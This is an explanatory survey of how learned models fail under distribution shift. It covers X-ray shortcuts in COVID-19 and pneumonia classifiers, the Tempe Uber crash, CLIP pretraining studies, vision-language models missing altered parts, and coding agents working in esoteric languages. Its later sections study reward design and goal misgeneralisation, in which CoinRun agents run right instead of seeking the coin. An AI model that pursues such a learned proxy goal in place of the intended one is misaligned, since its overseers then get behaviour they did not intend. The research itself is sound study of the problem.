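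Training and using a model at the same hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network told portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

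### COVID-19 models that read markers and posture

Each hospital in the pneumonia data had patients with and without the disease, but many early COVID-19 datasets took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind from 112,120 NIH X-rays labelled negative and 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly, as ground colour would if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand.

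DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from two Spanish X-ray collections, one negative and one positive, from the same region. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from their training sources, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Collecting the images from one region had not removed the problem, since the positive and negative images still came from separate collections.

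The researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models had a similar gap. The images from publications might have shown more obvious disease, but the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then edited X-rays to measure the importance of single features. In one test, they swapped the markers that show left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's output for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive X-ray, the probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker was not the network's only evidence. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

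Posture also affected the network's predictions. Shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the positive images but not of the negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. That is a large increase in the odds, although the network would still have classified the image as negative.

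The networks may also have learned real signs of disease. When the researchers trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs as well as altering the markers. But doing well at a new hospital does not prove that a model relies on those signs, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, networks could recognise at both sets of hospitals whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, which can be related to how ill a patient is. Zech and colleagues warn of a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Many of the positive X-rays show the chest tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

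*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* reports that its model flagged 17 of 38 X-rays that a radiologist had originally read as normal, all from patients with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19. The model may have detected signs of disease that the radiologist missed, but a shortcut could produce the same result if these X-rays shared markers or other traces with the rest of the positive images.

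DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that each hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. An X-ray's source would then no longer perfectly predict disease, although Zech's results show that it can still partly predict it if the share of positive cases differs between hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before using it. Each "detective" is a network that responds to one known shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.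 This test can find only shortcuts for which someone has built a detective.

Some studies still do not test their models at other hospitals. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* lists a 2024 study of severe pneumonia that used scans from 115 patients at a single centre and had no external test. The study's best model had an AUROC of 0.975 on one set of patients and 0.857 on another, so even results from one hospital can vary widely when the samples are small.

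In the *WILDS* test on lymph node tissue, models had to recognise tumours in microscope images from a hospital absent from training. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the new hospital. Tumours were equally common in the training and test images, so tumour frequency cannot explain the drop. Earlier research suggests that the main difference between hospitals is the tissue stain. Stain colour varied among the training hospitals, so the new hospital's colour is probably a new value of a familiar feature rather than a new feature.

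Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. CORAL, IRM and group DRO all had lower average accuracy there than ordinary training.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, describes a different failure from a learned system meeting something absent from its training, although people often cite the crash as an example of that.

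The vehicle's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
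| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

These predictions followed from design rules. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software gave each classified object a likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along it. The software gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted that the woman would cross, but only from her movement and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Whenever her classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road.

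The software also suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and limited how hard and how suddenly the vehicle could brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the vehicle about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the danger, but it needed about 40 metres to stop within those limits. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it had about 50 metres and needed about 42, so a correct prediction at that point, followed by immediate braking, could have prevented the collision.

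The vehicle's operators told investigators that during tests they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operators' training included dummies that simulated them. The company was therefore familiar with such crossings, but its engineers had not included them among the goals that the software could assign.

The unstable classification could still have involved a learning failure. If the classifier was a learned model, its training data might have included few examples of people pushing bicycles across a dark road, which would make this a rare combination of familiar features. A log of the classifier's answers cannot show whether this was so, because it does not include the training examples.

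After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version had both better classification and new rules, so the simulation does not show which change would have been enough.

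The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The crash is evidence that a missing case in a program can have fatal consequences, but only weak evidence about what learned models do with missing features.

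### Separating one change from many

Even when the whole system is a learned model, it may score lower in a new place simply because the task is harder there. *WILDS* gives the example of counting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. A model would do worse on those photographs even if all its training data came from the same region.

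To allow for this, *WILDS* compares two models on the same test images where possible. One is trained only on images from the original regions, and the other on a mixture that includes images from the test regions. For wheat, the first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%. Since the test was identical, the difference must come from the training data, not the difficulty of the fields.

The comparison used for the wildlife cameras and lymph node images is weaker because it relies on one model's scores on two different sets of images. The two sets of wildlife images are probably about equally difficult, since hundreds of cameras were divided between them at random. The lymph node images came from only five hospitals, so those two sets are more likely to differ in difficulty by chance.

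These results show that such failures occur in tasks people care about and can be large, but not how common they are. *WILDS* includes datasets chosen for their large drops in performance and leaves out others where a real change of conditions did little harm.

The better comparison also does not identify the feature responsible. Photographs from a new wheat region bring new varieties, light and growing conditions all at once, so adding them to the training data can fix the model without showing which of these it had lacked. Zech and colleagues could isolate the correlation between hospital and disease because they had enough patients to vary it while keeping the hospitals the same. DeGrave and colleagues could isolate the markers because they could cut a marker out of one X-ray and paste it into another. Nobody can change the light over a wheat field without also changing how the wheat looks.

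## Studies of what large pretrained models had already seen

Large pretrained models learn from hundreds of millions of images or from much of the text on the internet, so their training data probably includes most everyday features. These models do much better than older ones on many tests with unusual images, either because broad training has taught them to cope with new features or because the tests contain little that is new to them.

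Much of the research on this question uses CLIP, which has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training makes each image's list similar to its own caption's list and unlike the lists of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a cow" for each possible class, and CLIP picks the sentence whose list, treated as a vector, is closest in direction to the image's. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because nobody trains the model on labelled examples for the task. The name can be misleading, because the pretraining data included a great many captioned pictures of cows.

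### Taking the drawings out of the training data

CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet do. One possible reason is that its training data contained near-copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the tests and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by only 11% of its former value on sketches and by less on the other test sets.

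That left another explanation, because the training data still held around 11 million other drawings and similar images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) set out to remove those too. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, simplify or flatten it. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort about 200 million images. They kept only the images that the classifiers sorted with confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

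The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size and removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A CLIP model trained without renditions had about 0.4 times the accuracy, on most of the rendition tests, of a model trained on the same number of random web images. The ratio was about the same with 4 million images as with 57 million, so adding photographs alone did not close the gap. CLIP's skill with drawings therefore came largely from training on drawings.

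An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, so training on photographs does help a model recognize drawings. Models that trained on more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy. These results make sense if outline and texture are tied features. A drawing keeps an object's outline but not its texture. In photographs, a cow's outline nearly always comes with the texture of its hide, so training on photographs does little to make a model rely on the outline alone.

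The filter's precision was 98%, so around a million of the 57 million "natural" images may have been something else. A model that had never seen any drawings might score below 17.8%.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

A model may have seen thousands of drawings but very few ocarinas. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five pretraining datasets. They counted an example if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging network detected it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

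For CLIP, the results roughly follow

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of pretraining examples of the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the task. Suppose b is 10 percentage points, a value made up for illustration. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 then adds 10 points, but the next 10 points require 9,000 more examples, and the 10 after that require 90,000 more. The quality of generated images followed a similar pattern.

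The trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. To test rare concepts directly, they collected 130,000 photographs of 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on these photographs than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

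Such a correlation does not prove that rarity causes the errors, because rare concepts may also be harder. A wormsnake, for instance, looks much like other small brown snakes. Changing how often concepts appear in training gives better evidence. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) sampled rare concepts more often. On rare ImageNet classes, the resulting model beat one trained on twice as many examples, and it lost almost nothing on common classes.

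The formula describes concepts that a model has seen at least a few times. The logarithm is undefined at n = 0, so the formula cannot predict what happens with a feature that never occurred. It does show that a model may barely learn a feature even when an enormous dataset contains it. Over two-thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible rates.

A concept can also appear in a picture without appearing in its caption. In one dataset of 15 million images from the photo site Flickr, 36% of the images had no concept in common with their captions. If thousands of photographs show ear tags but no caption mentions them, CLIP trains on many examples of tags with little to link them to the words "ear tag".

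### Features in the data that the model did not learn

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied how pretraining affects results on DomainBed, the testbed on which specialised methods had failed to beat ordinary training in 2020. Newer methods start from the pretrained model CLIP and score much higher, so the researchers wanted to know whether the methods themselves had improved or had only started with better features.

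Having a close match among 400 million pretraining images only weakly predicted whether a test image would be classified correctly after the model was trained further on the other domains. A much better predictor was the *alignment score*, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and its correct label, measured before any further training.

The researchers split five DomainBed collections at an alignment score of 0.21. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the label often appeared as text in the image. The table shows average accuracy on the two parts. The last row is for a model that also trained on images from the test domain, which gives a rough idea of the accuracy that is achievable.

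| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Averaging weights during training | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained model | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary training made CLIP worse on the well-aligned images, presumably by overwriting useful features. CLIPood, the best single method, came within about 6 points of the last row on those images but was about 19 points below it on the others. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on pretrained features and learn few new ones that transfer.

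Many of the poorly aligned images are simply difficult, perhaps because the object is small or shares the picture with other things, and this explains part of the drop. Even the model that trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them. The split also uses the model's own score for the right answer, so low-scoring images are likely to be difficult. A low score does not show that anything was absent from the pretraining data, although the paper calls these images "out-of-pretraining". The model may have seen the objects without learning to connect them with their names.

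The wildlife photographs that Beery and colleagues collected are a clearer case. On the poorly aligned ones, CLIPood reached 19.9%, while the model trained on images from the test location reached 83.2%, so the photographs were not too difficult to classify. CLIPood needed something it had not learned from the internet or the other camera locations. This need not be a feature of the new location, because CLIP had also learned some species better than others.

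### Backgrounds at internet scale

More data could help a model separate features that usually appear together if it included more exceptions, such as cows on beaches, but it could also repeat the usual pairings on a larger scale. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* with a dataset called CounterAnimal. They took animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy changed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each kind, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

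Other models did worse on the hard group too. The table compares four versions of CLIP with a network trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, medium size | 400 million web images | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, medium size | 2 billion web images | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, medium size | 2 billion carefully filtered images | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
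| CLIP, largest size | 2 billion web images | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| Supervised network, medium size | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Five times as much web data made almost no difference, much as sixteen times as many photographs barely changed the background gap in ImageNet-9. Better filtering and a larger network helped more. Wang and colleagues also trained CLIP further on images whose background colour usually matched the object, with captions that named both the object and the colour. Naming the background did not make the model noticeably more robust than ordinary training did.

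The comparison is biased in favour of the ImageNet network because the researchers chose the groups by looking at where a CLIP model failed. A dataset built around the failures of an ImageNet network might have reversed the ranking. The result therefore shows that CLIP learned to rely on misleading backgrounds of its own, but not that it relies on backgrounds more than older networks do.

Researchers also dispute how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, so its pose changes along with the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid parts of each image from CLIP to find which parts supported its answer. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors, respectively, were based mainly on the background. In most errors, CLIP confused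 similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) agrees that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain the gaps.

But this method can miss errors caused by the absence of a familiar background. Suppose a polar bear's shape adds 2 points to the score for "polar bear" and 2.5 to the score for "brown bear", while snow adds 1 point to "polar bear". On snow, "polar bear" wins by 3 to 2.5. On grass, "brown bear" wins by 2.5 to 2, and its whole score comes from the animal. The method would classify this error as a confusion between animals, although the missing snow caused it.

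Agarwal and colleagues also found a large background effect in their own test, which used an image generator to place 33 kinds of object on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no drop for some kinds of object and a drop of more than 50 points for others. The generator may also have altered the objects, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

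### Extra legs and missing handlebars

Current chatbots that accept images use a newer design than CLIP, combining an image network with a large language model, but they still make errors that look like the result of tied features. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to animals or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their counts were right only 17% of the time on average, and only 2.5% for mammals with five legs. About three-quarters of all their answers would have been right for the usual version.

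The models' perfect score on the original pictures does not prove that they could count, because a model can answer "four" for a dog without counting the legs in the picture. But poor counting alone would produce scattered errors, and the models kept giving the same familiar number. Accuracy rose by 21 points when the researchers removed the backgrounds, so the backgrounds had been helping to trigger the usual answer.

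Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, tested nine newer models in October 2026 and found a related weakness. They edited 452 photographs to remove one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, and asked the models whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly for 94–100% of the original photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash noticed the missing part in 70% of the edited photographs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 47% and the weakest model in 40%, while people noticed it in 98%. All nine models missed the same 73 removals.

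The models also often failed to notice that a part had been removed when the researchers named no parts and asked them to list every part they could see, so the wording of the question is not the main cause. When the researchers told a model after its first answer that a detector had not found the part, the average rose from 51% to 66%.

In nearly every photograph of a bicycle, the frame, wheels and handlebar appear together. A model can therefore answer "Is there a handlebar?" by recognising the bicycle, and this will seldom cause an error during training. The training data of these models includes many examples of handlebars and of empty space, but few of a bicycle with empty space where the handlebar should be. Like the cow on sand, this is a rare combination.

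Luo and colleagues tested whether the activations of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, contained information about the change. A simple classifier using these activations separated edited from original photographs better than the model's own answers did. The model could be detecting the missing part but still giving the usual answer. But the classifier may have picked up traces left by the editing software, because when it used only the activations for a small area of the image, it did as well on an area far from the missing part as on the part itself.

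### New classes and new meanings

All these results concern features or combinations that were rare or absent in training. Training data cannot teach a model the importance of a feature that never varied in the data. This limit does not prevent a model from combining known features in new ways, or from learning about a new feature from information it receives after training, so the results do not imply that pretrained models can only repeat what they have seen.

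An image model that has never seen a zebra may still recognise one from a description if it has learned from many captions what horses and stripes look like. A user can describe the new class as "a horse with black and white stripes". The text network turns this description into numbers that favour images with a horse's shape and stripes. These numbers set the weights for two features the model had already learned. If stripes had never varied in training, or no caption had ever mentioned them, the same description would help little.

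A prompt can also provide evidence of how much a feature matters. Suppose a chatbot can detect ear tags, but its training data included nothing about a particular farm. If the farmer writes in the prompt that only cows there wear tags, or includes ten labelled photographs in which only the cows do, the chatbot may then use a tag to identify a cow in fog, although its weights have not changed. If all ten photographs had shown untagged animals, they would have provided no more evidence about what a tag indicates than the training data did.

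*CL-bench* (2026) tested how well models learn from prompts. It gave them 500 documents or other contexts containing knowledge that pretraining had not taught them, with 1,899 tasks that required it. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks, though later models may do better. A low score does not show whether a model failed to learn a new rule from the text or learned it and then applied it badly.

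### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming allows a more controlled test, because researchers can keep a problem the same and change only the language of the answer. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models 80 short problems to solve in programming languages invented mainly as puzzles. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight single-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. The code-sharing site GitHub listed about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like a play.

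The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. No model solved more than 6.2% of them in any of the five unfamiliar languages when given the language's documentation in the prompt. Adding three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 points. Examples help more when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, which is derived from Python.

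One possible explanation for these figures is that the models could not apply familiar algorithms in an unfamiliar language. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then ran models as agents on the same problems, letting them write files and run programs any number of times. The table compares the results for GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting.

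| Language | One attempt with documentation | Up to five attempts with test feedback | Agent that can run code freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

An agent can experiment with a programming language by running a short program and reading the output. It can change one symbol, leave the rest alone and see what happens. Training lacked this kind of variation or contained too little of it.

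Experiments were only part of the explanation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly. They wrote Python programs to generate the code, which let them track memory cells with named variables. When the researchers banned this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well generating the code from JavaScript or Rust as from Python, so the advantage came from using a familiar language.

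Telling weaker agents about the strategy did not help them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems by itself and 12 with written advice to generate the code. It solved 64 when the researchers also gave it a small library of Python tools for doing so. With the same library, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to 7. Recombination thus depends on having usable parts as well as knowing that they can be combined, and some models fail even with both.

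Sharma and colleagues chose programming languages that are rare but not absent in training data, and all the models had probably seen some Brainfuck. The languages are also hard for people, so rarity alone does not explain the low scores without tools. Even so, the agents' results are strong evidence that failing on the first attempt is not a fixed limit.

### New proofs from known definitions

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that had been open for many years. No earlier text contained these proofs, so a model that could only repeat its training data would not have produced them.

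Calling this recombination explains very little, because everything anyone writes is an arrangement of familiar symbols. It is more useful to distinguish answers that are hard to find from answers that the available information does not determine. A proof shows that its result follows from definitions and axioms mathematicians already had, so the information was sufficient and the difficulty lay in finding the argument. A million photographs of untagged animals, by contrast, do not determine whether a farmer tags only cows, however well a model reasons about them.

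## Experiments with learned rewards and goals

The models so far mostly answered questions, but a system that acts must also learn what to aim for. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number called a reward after each step. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to raise the total reward. If a feature never varied in training, the rewards contain no information about how good or bad it is.

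### A reward written for terrain without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Alice expects only dirt and grass, but in use the robot encounters lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives through lava whenever that shortens the route.

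Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and takes account of the environment Alice had in mind. The reward for a route ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts the squares of each terrain on the route and w gives each terrain a weight. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average counts for the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in the training environment. The method assumes that Alice tends to write weights that produce good routes there, as judged by the true weights w*:

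P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃),

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before anyone sees Alice's reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and would be zero for any other reward Alice might have written. The formula therefore always multiplies the lava weight by zero. If the terrain weights are independent under P(w), seeing Alice's reward doesn't change the probabilities for the lava weight.

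This uncertainty protects the robot only if its planner uses it. Suppose that crossing one square of lava saves four steps that cost 0.1 each, and that three weights sampled for lava are −2, 0 and +2. Their average is 0, so a planner that maximises the average reward crosses the lava and saves 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the route that maximises

Σₜ min_w w·φ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the robot's position at step t and the minimum is over the sampled weights. Crossing now costs 2 to save 0.4, so the robot goes around.

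The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contained 5% lava. When one of the inputs indicated lava directly, the cautious planner reliably avoided it. In a harder version, each square was described by 50 numbers that depended on its terrain, and none of them stood for lava. The method still worked well when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. All methods had much more trouble when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as target.

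Another test used tied features, two sensors that always agreed in training. At test time, lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on the other. The written reward relied on one sensor, although the same weights on the other would have fitted the training data equally well. The cautious planner went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. Like DivDis, the method keeps several rules that fit the data, but it uses them to avoid risk instead of collecting more labels.

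The caution applies to everything unfamiliar, so the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward has low variance across the sampled weights, and the reward for the gold has high variance for the same reason as the reward for the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer in such cases. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. For example, probably no linear reward would fit if the inputs were raw colour values.

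### A coin that was always in the same place

Even a correctly written reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this problem, showing that when training is ambiguous between two goals, it may produce the wrong one in new situations.

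After training on 100,000 levels, the agent was tested on levels with the coin placed at random. It still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal.

The agent still picked up many coins because they lay in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

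Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same system had learned different goals from the same levels and rewards. The *actor* chooses the moves, while the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest near the wall at the end of the level. They then made that wall passable. The actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was higher before the wall than beyond it. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to keep going right.

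### How much variation is enough

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position in every level, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. The agent got better at finding cheese in random places, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

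In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of very small amounts of variation. They mixed ordinary levels with a share α of levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one require different actions.

| Task | Intended goal | Wrong goal that fits most training levels | Share α at which ordinary training succeeded |
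|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few training levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent.

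Their remedy concentrates training on levels where the agent has high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method selects more of those levels. They prove that an ideal version prevents goal misgeneralisation, with an error that depends on how precisely training minimises the regret. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods they tried succeeded when α was 1%, and some succeeded at lower values.

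The practical methods need a good estimate of the best achievable score. In the keys and chests task, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were biased. The methods also need levels where the goals call for different behavior. When α was zero, the most flexible method succeeded only if its random edits to existing levels could move the cheese away from the corner. The reward must also be correct in the new levels, and Alice's reward would be wrong on a map with lava.

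### Choosing between two unfamiliar objects

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line at test time, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the agent's preference for colour was a default of the learner.

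*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such defaults in 108 agents trained to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another. The agents were tested on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. A model that gave each object one score per agent correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though the agents had never had to choose between these objects in training.

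Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the gem. Brown and Young attribute this to their use of convolutional networks, but Langosco and colleagues also used them. So which feature a network favours by default may depend on the particular shapes, colours or training details.

Earlier goals also persisted. Brown and Young's model of this gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to get an object's value. In a simplified version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on a goal with features φ changes the weights by

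w ← w + ((c − w·φ) / ‖φ‖²) · φ,

which raises the goal's value to a fixed level c. Let c be 4 and start all weights at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" weights of 2 each. Further training on a red ring starts from a value of 2, so it adds 1 to "red" and 1 to "ring". The final weights are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring, whereas training on the red ring alone would have given "ring" a weight of 2.

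Brown and Young found the same pattern in their agents. The agents kept valuing features of the first goal, and they learned less about a new feature when the second goal shared another feature with the first. "Blue" stays at zero in this simplified model because neither goal was blue, much as a weight outside the span of the training inputs keeps its starting value. In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and features can affect one another. The experiments used one kind of network, simple mazes and a single random seed for each agent.

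### Rewards learned from comparisons

Writing a reward by hand is often difficult, so developers also train a *reward model* on comparisons between pairs of behaviours. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers behaviour B to behaviour A is

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the total reward the model assigns. Training finds an r that makes the recorded preferences likely, and reinforcement learning then uses that r to train an agent.

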